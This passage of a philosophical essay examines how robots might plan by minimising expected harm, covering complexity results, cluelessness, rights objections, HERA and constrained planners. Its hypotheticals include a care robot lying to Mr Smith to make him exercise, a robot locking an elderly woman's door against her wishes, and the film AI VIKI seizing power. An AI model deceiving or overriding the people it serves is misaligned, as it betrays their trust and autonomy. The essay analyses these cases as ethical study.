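Planning is harder still when the robot can't observe everything that matters. If it always knows its state, it can solve an MDP in a time that grows no faster than a power of the number of states. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning over a limited number of steps with a POMDP, in which the robot only partially observes its state, is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. With no limit on the number of steps, finding the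 best policy is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it in every case.

Another of Stenseke's examples is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. An unwatched child may get into mischief, so the manager has to keep reallocating attention. This is a version of the restless bandit problem, for which finding even an approximately optimal policy is intractable in general. A robot that looks after several people in a care home has a similar task.

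Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The argument concerns exact solutions and the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that a robot will choose badly in an ordinary hallway. With four actions, for example, the robot has only 64 ordered plans to check. Stenseke sets approximate solutions aside because someone would have to say how far from the best action is still acceptable. That question is more useful for a robot, and it can be stated precisely as how much expected harm a plan may add to the lowest possible total. A plan that adds 0.000001 expected deaths per trip is a small error for one robot, but it would cause about seven more deaths a year across a fleet that makes 7.3 million trips annually.

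Stenseke finds intractable problems in other moral theories too, both in following general rules and in learning to be virtuous. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, had already placed consequentialism and deontology, which judges actions by duties, in equivalent complexity classes. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) extended ethical principles from single actions to whole plans and studied how hard it is to judge those plans. According to Stenseke, the same group later found that checking a plan against some deontological principles takes time proportional to its length, while checking it against utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. A robot can check for forbidden actions just by reading the plan, but to check that the plan has the best consequences, it also has to know that no other plan would do better.

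### What makes the problem smaller

The Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, helps most. All the sequences that lead to the same state then have the same future, so the robot needs to work out that future only once. Suppose the robot and a person can each be on any of 100 squares of floor, which gives 10,000 states. The robot has ten actions, and each can lead to ten different states because the person may move in different ways. Planning twenty steps ahead then takes 10,000 × 10 × 10 × 20 = 20 million calculations, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

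This saving shrinks quickly as the state grows. With four people on the same floor, there are 10 billion states, and each action can lead to 10,000 others. The same calculation then takes 2 × 10¹⁶ steps, or nearly eight months at a billion steps a second. The state must also include anything the robot has to remember. If it matters whether each person has noticed the robot, there are 16 times as many states.

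Planners often keep the calculation manageable by fixing a short list of complete routes in advance. For a fixed route, the robot can treat each person separately, so four people take only four times as much computation as one. But the robot can't adapt a fixed route to what people do until it plans again.

Monte Carlo simulation also saves work, because its accuracy depends on the number of samples rather than the number of possible futures. Comparing 100 routes with 1,000 samples each takes 100,000 simulations. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng showed in 2002 that sampling can also find a nearly optimal policy, with work that doesn't depend on the number of states. The work still grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten actions and ten samples of each, five steps take about 10 billion simulated moves and ten steps take about 10²⁰.

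A short horizon limits this growth. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 sequences over five steps, compared with 10²⁰ over twenty. But a robot that plans only five steps ahead ignores everything that happens after the fifth step.

### Beyond the planning horizon

Suppose the front camera of a driverless car fails just after a bend on a fast road. The car can stop in its lane or drive slowly, with its remaining sensors, to a lay-by 400 metres ahead. At 30 km/h this takes 48 seconds. If it stops in the lane, it will stand there for about ten minutes while other vehicles come round the bend. With invented figures, the expected harm is as follows:

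| Action | First five seconds | Afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 0.00001 | 0.00040 | 0.00041 |
| Drive to the lay-by | 0.00002 | 0.00017 | 0.00019 |

A planner that looks five seconds ahead stops in the lane, which more than doubles the total expected harm. The car then stays there every time it recalculates, because the danger from behind is only about 0.000003 in any five seconds, while setting off adds 0.00002. Each choice is the safest one within the planner's horizon. The simulated robot of Dennis and colleagues likewise made the safest choice within its horizon by moving to a safe corner, but then it often couldn't reach the people it had to protect.

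Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018) point out that it doesn't always make sense to judge each action in a plan in isolation. They suggest evaluating the whole plan, and perhaps comparing it with other plans that reach the same goal.

The car can add to each five-second plan an estimate of the harm that follows from the state in which the plan ends. Chess programs do the same when they score a position instead of playing the game to its end. For "standing in a lane behind a bend", the designers can calculate the estimate from the number of vehicles per minute and how often drivers fail to stop in time. If it is 0.0004, the planner chooses the lay-by without looking any further ahead. Simulating ten minutes of traffic instead wouldn't help much, because nobody can predict a particular lorry's movements that far ahead.

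A discount factor can also give later harm almost no weight. If the planner multiplies harm by 0.95 for each half-second step, a death one minute from now counts only 0.2% as much as a death now. Even with a long planning horizon, harm beyond the first half-minute then hardly affects the choice.

### When thinking does harm

A better plan can arrive too late. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the car can slow by 8 m/s every second. It needs 14.1 metres to stop, so it misses the pedestrian if it brakes at once. The last column uses the invented injury curve for pedestrians:

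| Computing time before braking | Speed at impact | Chance of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| None | No impact | 0 |
| 0.1 seconds | 3.0 m/s | 2% |
| 0.3 seconds | 7.5 m/s | 11% |
| 0.5 seconds | 10.2 m/s | 25% |

Computing is therefore one of the robot's actions, with its own expected harm. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in 1991. The robot should keep computing only if doing so is expected to reduce the harm of its choice by more than the delay adds. In the inhaler example, each second of waiting adds 0.0000025 to the resident's expected harm. If another second of planning has a 2% chance of finding a route that lowers expected harm by 0.0001, the expected gain is 0.000002. This is less than the harm added by waiting, so the robot should set off.

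The robot can't always calculate exactly whether predicting more consequences is worth the delay, because that calculation also takes time, and so does deciding whether to do it. Designers can stop the regress with a simple rule, such as a fixed time limit. They can also use a planner that has a usable answer ready almost immediately and keeps improving it until the robot has to act.

The robot's actions while it computes matter just as much. The car can start braking at once and use the next half-second to decide whether to swerve as well. A robot carrying tea in an empty room can stand still and think for ten seconds, and the delay does almost no harm. But a robot on a staircase with someone behind it can't safely stand still to think.

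### Effects that nobody can foresee

A faster computer could extend the horizon from five seconds to several minutes, but it couldn't predict the next thousand years. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that effects that far ahead leave us with almost no idea which actions have the best consequences. He started from the fact that small changes in timing affect who is born. If a robot holds up a visitor for ten seconds, she may get home slightly later, and a child she conceives that night may grow from a different sperm cell. That child will affect other people's timing and may have descendants, so the differences keep spreading. In Lenman's example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

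The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. Passing the visitor slowly might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might passing her fast, and the robot has no evidence that either is more likely to. The distant effects have the same expected value for both actions, so passing slowly remains better by 0.00037, the difference in foreseeable harm.

The reply works only for expected consequences. Suppose the difference between the two actions' distant effects is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 deaths. Passing slowly then has about a 50.000015% chance of having the better actual consequences. If acts are judged by their actual results, the robot's calculation is barely better than a coin toss at finding the right act.

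Lenman wasn't satisfied with the reply that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. He compared the foreseeable effects to a dog's broken leg in the planning of the D-Day landings. If a commander had no idea which of two plans would save more soldiers, knowing that one would break a dog's leg would give him only an extremely weak reason to prefer the other. The comparison shows that the foreseeable harm is small relative to what is at stake. But the harm is no smaller in itself, and the robot has nothing else to base its choice on.

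Lenman also doubted the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. In general the rule is unreliable, because its results depend on how someone divides the possibilities. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defended a narrower use of it. For every way in which passing slowly could lead to one distant future and passing fast to another, there is a matching way with the two futures swapped, and the evidence supports both equally. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it gives no reason to worry about everyday decisions.

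In complex cluelessness, by contrast, there are reasons to expect a systematic effect in one direction, reasons to expect one in the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is giving to charities that distribute bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which may affect the size of the population, and this could be good or bad for later generations. These effects don't cancel by symmetry. If someone's evidence allows any estimate of them from strongly negative to strongly positive, her choice of estimate can determine which action she judges best.

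### Robots, designers and everyone else

A robot choosing how to pass someone in a hallway mostly faces simple cluelessness. Its speed has no known tendency to make the distant future better or worse, so the robot can ignore the distant future without adding expected harm.

A robot's designers can face the complex kind. Suppose a robot fetches things for a frail woman, saving her ten walks a day, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a serious fall. This prevents an average of 0.0365 falls a year. But she may lose strength from sitting more. If she still takes twenty walks a day and each becomes 50% more dangerous, the extra falls exactly cancel the benefit. A study of people with such robots could measure this effect, so the uncertainty is ordinary and may not last. Nobody can run a similar study on the effects of cheap driverless taxis over the next century. The taxis may reduce drunk driving,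 draw passengers away from trains and change where people build houses, and some of these effects may outweigh the injuries that the cars prevent.

The hallway robot's choice may be complex too, because it changes the chance that someone dies. If saving a child from malaria has unclear effects on later generations, so does saving a visitor from a fatal fall. But the same would be true of a nurse who helps the visitor down the hallway or an ambulance crew that answers her call. Lenman's argument is an objection to consequentialism, whoever follows it and however they calculate, so it gives no reason to prefer a human carer to a machine.

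The short horizon is a bigger problem for machines than for people. A human driver whose windscreen cracked just after a bend would probably think of the traffic behind her without simulating it, while a planner ignores that traffic unless its designers include it. Robots that share software also repeat the same choice. Stopping in a bad place makes one road dangerous for ten minutes when a single driver does it, but a fleet with the same fault would do it after every bend.

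## Moral objections to judging each act separately

Suppose a heavy bookcase is tipping towards a man asleep in an armchair. It has a 5% chance of killing him and will otherwise miss him. A household robot can catch it only by shoving past a woman in the doorway, which is certain to sprain her wrist. On the US transport scale, her minor injury counts as 0.003 of a death and the danger to him as 0.05, so a robot that minimises expected harm shoves her. If this happened 100,000 times, shoving would prevent 5,000 deaths, and the sprained wrists would count as 300 deaths.

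Suppose also that all these numbers are right. The robot would then shove her for any chance of death above 0.3%. At a 5% chance it would break her wrist, because a moderate injury counts as 0.047. It would also break one person's wrist to save two others from the same injury. Some people object to all these choices. Many more would object if the robot could stop the bookcase only by pushing the woman against it, so that her body held it up. But if she still only sprained her wrist, the expected harm would be the same as before, so the robot would make the same choice.

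### Sacrifice and rights

In *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, Grau (2009) argues that robots shouldn't treat people as a utilitarian would, even if the robots calculate correctly. He starts from the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which a computer called VIKI seizes power to protect humanity from itself. Nothing in the film suggests that VIKI has miscalculated, so viewers who want it to lose must object to something other than its estimates.

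Grau considers two objections to utilitarianism. The first comes from Bernard Williams, who described a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams thought that the man should save his wife simply because she is his wife, and that looking for an impartial justification would be "one thought too many". Grau finds this persuasive for people, whose attachments and projects give their lives meaning, but designers can build a robot that has neither.

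The second objection, from John Rawls, applies however the robot is designed, because it concerns the people whom the robot affects. Someone can sensibly accept a painful injection now to avoid an illness later, because she gets the benefit herself. Rawls thought that utilitarianism wrongly extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if the person who suffers and the person who benefits were the same. The woman in the doorway, for example, gets nothing in return for her sprained wrist. Grau gives the example of a doctor who kills a healthy, lonely patient and uses his organs to save five others. The patient gets nothing in return either, and Grau thinks we have individual rights largely to prevent this.

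A utilitarian can reply that the man in the armchair is a separate person too, and that nobody compensates him for a 5% chance of death if the robot holds back. If neither of them knew who would be in the armchair and who in the doorway, each would have an average expected harm of 0.025 without the shove and 0.0015 with it, so both would choose a robot that shoves.

The same argument seems to justify killing one patient to give his organs to five others, since someone equally likely to be any of the six people would prefer that five survive. Utilitarians usually reply that the killing would have further consequences, such as people avoiding hospitals. They are probably right about those consequences, but this reply makes the patient's safety depend on the chance that other people find out. Grau holds that the killing would violate the patient's rights even if nobody found out.

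An absolute right not to face risks for someone else's benefit would be too strong. When the robot passes the frail visitor slowly to deliver the inhaler, it imposes an expected harm of 0.00004 on her entirely for the resident's sake. Someone who accepts that but forbids the shove must either set a threshold between 0.00004 and 0.003 or find another difference, such as the robot's certainty that it will hurt the woman.

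Grau also discusses a scene in which a robot rescues a detective with a 45% chance of survival instead of a girl with an 11% chance. If he would live another 40 years and she another 75, rescuing him saves 18 expected years of life, while rescuing her would save about 8. Grau thinks the detective resents the calculation itself. But the robot doesn't injure the girl or use her to save him, so the objection about rights doesn't apply to this choice.

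### Harm that the robot could prevent

Under act utilitarianism, letting the bookcase fall on the man is as bad as pushing it onto him. The robot therefore has to count every injury it could prevent by doing something else. Suppose a neighbour on a ladder has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a severe injury unless someone holds the ladder. At the US transport values, holding it is worth about $378, far more than a clean kitchen floor, so the robot should stop mopping and go next door. Most owners wouldn't mind this happening once, but there is nearly always someone nearby whom the robot could make a little safer, so it might never finish the floor.

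Critics say this demands too much when the agent is a person. A robot has no life of its own to give up, but its owner paid for it and wants her floor mopped. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, call a version of this problem a positive moral loop. Their example is a system that manages a company's investments and gives to charity until the company is bankrupt. They give their planner a budget that limits how much it may spend before it reaches its ordinary goal. A utilitarian can accept such a budget, because nobody would buy a robot that never did its chores, so it would prevent no injuries.

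The extra weight, λ, on counterfactual harm is a compromise between counting all preventable harm and ignoring it. If standing still is the default, the robot would shove the woman only when λ is below about 15.7.

### Risks people accept for themselves

Suppose an 80-year-old woman walks down some steep steps to her garden every morning, with a 1-in-20,000 chance of a serious injury each time. At the US values, the expected harm is about $75 a morning. She wouldn't pay $75 to see the garden, so the calculation seems to imply that a robot should lock the back door.

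A utilitarian can say this calculation is mistaken because the value of a statistical life is an average, and this woman would rather see her garden than avoid the risk. If she knows how dangerous the steps are, her choice is better evidence of what the walk is worth to her than the average is. The robot can correct her if she underestimates the danger.

People are sometimes wrong about what is good for them. A robot might have good evidence that a woman would be happier overall with her door locked and some flowers on the windowsill. Act utilitarianism would then favour locking the door, while many people would say that the decision is hers. Grau suggests that paternalism offends people largely because those who practise it often don't have the other person's best interests in mind. If so, part of the offence should disappear when the robot's estimates are right. The rest is about who is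 entitled to decide, which a utilitarian can count only through its effects, such as the woman's anger at being locked in.

Consent also matters when a robot hurts one person to help another. If the woman in the doorway sees the bookcase and shouts "Push me!", hardly anyone would object to the shove, although her wrist would hurt just as much. But consent covers only the person who gives it. The older woman can accept the danger of her own steps, but her leaking gas stove also endangers the family upstairs, and she can't consent for them.

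### How people respond to the robot

Suppose some children discover that a robot stops whenever they jump in front of it. Stopping delays the robot by ten seconds, which adds 0.000025 to the expected harm of the resident it is helping. Steering slowly round the children adds 0.00003, including the risk of bumping into one of them. Stopping is better each time if the robot considers that occasion alone. But if it stops, the children play the game four more times, and if it steers round them, they lose interest after one more:

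| Response | Expected harm each time | Times they play | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.000025 | 5 | 0.000125 |
| Steer round them | 0.000030 | 2 | 0.000060 |

An act utilitarian can count the later games, because they are consequences of how the robot responds to the first one. A planner that scores one act at a time misses them because they happen after its planning horizon and because its model treats the children's behaviour as fixed.

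Pedestrians can exploit automated cars in the same way. For a car, though, braking is still right after counting the later effects, because hitting one pedestrian does more harm than a great many delays. Cities would have to discourage the habit by other means, such as fences or fines.

Robots can also cause harm by being unpredictable. Suppose the robots in a care home normally keep to the left of the corridor. On one trip in five, moving to the right would reduce expected harm by 0.00002, so a robot that moved over on those trips would reduce it by an average of 0.000004 per trip. But the residents could no longer rely on it to keep left, and if they got in its way more often as a result, this might add 0.00001 to the expected harm of every trip. A robot that always kept left would then cause 0.000006 less expected harm per trip. On average, each move to the right reduces expected harm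 by 0.00002 immediately but adds 0.00005 later.

Adding this later harm to the sum doesn't completely solve the problem, because a particular move to the right may cause much less of it than the average move. If no resident is watching, the move causes none, so the robot moves over. If the residents have already stopped trusting the robot, one more move also causes none. The robot then keeps moving over, and the residents never have a reason to trust it again.

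The residents are responding to how the robot generally decides. A single trip may not change that, but the robot's designer can. Releasing the software is also an act, and its consequences include how people respond to every robot that runs it. An act-utilitarian designer may therefore have to build a robot that doesn't follow act utilitarianism.

### Rules and two-level utilitarianism

According to rule utilitarianism, an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. The theory fits robots well, since every copy of the software follows the same rules. The usual objection is that the theory sometimes requires people to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good, even though the purpose of the rule was to do good.

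A rule utilitarian can add an exception for each such case, but with enough exceptions the rule leads to the same acts as act utilitarianism. For the robots in the corridor, an exception is useful only if the residents can predict when it applies. Residents can learn "keep left unless a wheelchair is coming", but not "keep left unless moving right has a lower expected harm".

The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a two-level theory. At the first level, people follow simple rules that they can apply without much thought. At the second level, they apply the principle of utility directly to dilemmas that the rules don't settle. Bauer (2020), in *Expanding Nallur's Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, recommends this design for machines:

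1. The robot checks its rules, which may be general or apply only to one kind of work, such as elder care.
2. If the rules settle what to do, it follows them.
3. If they don't, and it has enough time and information, it calculates which action has the best consequences.
4. It uses the result to build further rules for later cases.

Bauer contrasts this with a 2015 proposal by Lucas and Comstock, whose machine would calculate first and use rules only when it ran out of time. The order matters in the bookcase example. If Bauer's robot has a rule against injuring bystanders, it doesn't shove the woman, and the man faces a 5% chance of death. A robot that calculates first will shove her if it finishes the sum in time, so her wrist may depend on the speed of its processor. (Lucas and Comstock also want decisions that make some people happier without making anyone unhappy. Taken literally, that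 would forbid the shove.)

Hooker rejects the two-level theory because he thinks people would lose confidence in rules if a calculation of utility settled the conflicts between them. Bauer thinks a definite way to settle conflicts could increase that confidence. In his design, the calculation alone couldn't overrule "keep left", so the care home's residents could still rely on that rule.

The fourth step is riskier because any error in the calculation behind a new rule becomes part of the rule, and the robot then repeats the error without calculating again. Because of the optimiser's curse, the robot is likely to have underestimated the harm of the action it chose. Designers could reduce this risk by treating each new rule as provisional until the robot has enough experience of following it.

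Two-level utilitarianism only partly answers Grau's objection about rights. A rule protects the woman in the doorway, but only as long as that rule has the best consequences overall.

### One case under several principles

A robot can also apply moral constraints before it calculates expected harm, and reject some actions however good their consequences. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe software that judges the same case by several ethical principles. In one case, a care robot must get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It falsely tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. He believes the robot, starts exercising and becomes healthy.

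HERA represents the case as a chain of causes, from the lie to the false belief, then to motivation, exercise and health. The false belief has a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. Lying therefore scores −1 + 5 = 4, and not lying scores −5. The principles work as follows:

- The utilitarian principle permits an option only if no other has a higher total.
- The do-no-harm principle forbids causing harm. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, define this as a harm, present at the end of a plan, that leaving out some of the robot's actions would have avoided.
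- The principle of double effect permits an act if the act isn't bad in itself, the agent intends something good and nothing bad, no bad effect is a means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad.
- The Pareto principle permits an option unless another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

| Principle | Lie to Mr Smith | Don't lie |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden |
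| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted |

The do-no-harm verdicts come from applying the definition to this case, and the others are from the HERA paper. (Its text also calls not lying permissible under double effect, because not lying causes nothing.)

The principles disagree because they treat the false belief differently. The utilitarian principle counts it as a loss of 1, outweighed by a gain of 10. The do-no-harm principle forbids the lie because Mr Smith wouldn't have the false belief without it. The lie meets four of the five conditions of double effect but fails the one about means, because the robot uses the false belief to get him to exercise.

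A utilitarian could still object that the model leaves out what happens if Mr Smith discovers the lie. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he does, and that he then ignores the robot's warnings about his medicines, causing a harm of 20. The score for lying falls to 4 − 10 = −6, so the robot should tell the truth, though it should still lie if there is no chance that he will find out.

Do-no-harm and double effect differ on one trolley problem but agree on another. In the first, someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. Do-no-harm forbids this, while double effect permits it because the one death is a side effect. In the second, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a big man off a footbridge onto the track, and both principles forbid it. According to Lindner and colleagues, double effect forbids the push both because pushing is bad in itself and because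 the man's death is a means to saving the five.

The second reason depends on the model treating "on the track" and "dead" as a single fact. If these were separate facts, the man's presence on the track would save the five and his death would be a side effect. Similarly, when the robot pushes the woman against the bookcase, her body holds it up and her sprained wrist is a side effect. To make the robot distinguish this from shoving past her, a designer may have to manually label the push as bad.

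The definitions produce other odd results:

- HERA's version of double effect permits the crew of a sinking boat to throw one man overboard to save three others. He would have drowned anyway, so by HERA's test the crew don't cause his death.
- The do-no-harm principle considers only harm that remains at the end of the plan, so it would permit a sprained wrist that healed in time. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel suggest adding a permanent record of each injury to the model.
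- A stricter principle based on Asimov's first law also forbids letting avoidable harm happen. In both trolley problems, it forbids every option.

HERA handles uncertainty about what people value, but not about what an action will cause. In one example, a robot starts with no idea whether cakes or deaths are good. After seeing someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, it is 80% confident that baking a cake is permissible under the utilitarian principle, and 20% confident that killing three people is. That 20% is a good reason to give a robot some fixed constraints while it learns. But in the bookcase example, where the man has a 5% chance of dying, HERA would have to assume either that he will die or that he won't.

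### Constraints on a whole policy

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, add a moral constraint to a Markov decision process. The planner solves

maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

where π is a policy, V^π is its expected reward for completing the task, and ρ is a moral principle that classes each policy as moral or immoral. Svegliato and colleagues criticise systems such as Winfield's consequence engine for considering only the robot's immediate reaction, whereas their planner judges whole policies.

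This method keeps morality out of the reward because small changes to rewards can produce large changes in behaviour, and moral requirements and progress on a task have no obvious common unit. In a user study, planning and robotics experts made fewer errors and worked faster with this method than when they modified the decision model directly.

For each state *s* and action *a*, the planner calculates μ(s, a), the expected number of times the robot will take that action in that state, with later times discounted. To forbid a state *f*, the designer requires

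T(s, a, f) × μ(s, a) = 0 for every s and a

so the robot never takes an action that has any chance of leading to *f*. Constraints of this kind are linear, which allows standard software to find the best permitted policy.

If the designer forbids any state in which the frail visitor is injured, the robot has to wait. Svegliato and colleagues define the price of morality as the largest loss in value that the constraint causes in any state. If value here is the negative of expected harm, the loss is 0.00090 − 0.00028 = 0.00062. If the designer also forbids any state in which the resident has a severe attack, no policy satisfies both constraints. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and say its developer should reconsider its moral implications.

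Another of their constraints limits the expected penalty for neglecting moral duties instead of requiring it to be zero. A designer could similarly limit the expected harm that the robot imposes on one person for the sake of others. With a limit of 0.001 per action, the robot could pass the visitor slowly (an expected harm of 0.00004) but couldn't shove the woman in the doorway (0.003). This matches many people's judgments. But the robot also couldn't shove her if the bookcase were certain to kill ten people, which few defenders of rights would accept. The designer would therefore have to decide how large a disaster must be before the limit no longer applies.

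Later work develops this approach. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, extend it to problems where the planner needs a moral community, the group whose interests count. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the constraint in a logic of obligation. Their agent learns a policy that no small permitted change would improve, although a very different policy might be better. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes filtering out actions likely to violate a moral constraint. The agent may then follow any sequence of actions that keeps the chance of a violation low enough.

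Kolker and colleagues object that constrained planners may find no moral solution, and they designed their planner to choose the least objectionable policy instead. In their main example, Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, or 84% overall. He can also take insulin from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he does, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and stealing has one of −5.

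Their planner imagines looking back on the decision from each possible outcome. An outcome counts against a policy if another policy could have led to a better one and was also the better choice in advance. The planner then picks the policy with the lowest probability of such outcomes, added up over all the moral theories it considers. For these two policies, the probabilities are as follows:

| Moral theory | Waiting | Stealing |
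|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.84 | 0 |
| Never steal | 0 | 1 |
| Both, ranked equally | 0.84 | 1 |

Hal should steal the insulin if utilitarianism has priority over the rule against stealing, and wait if the rule has priority. Kolker and colleagues leave this ranking to the owners, regulators and people affected. Ranking the two theories equally favors the rule in this case. Hal should then wait, because an 84% chance of his death counts for less than a certain theft.
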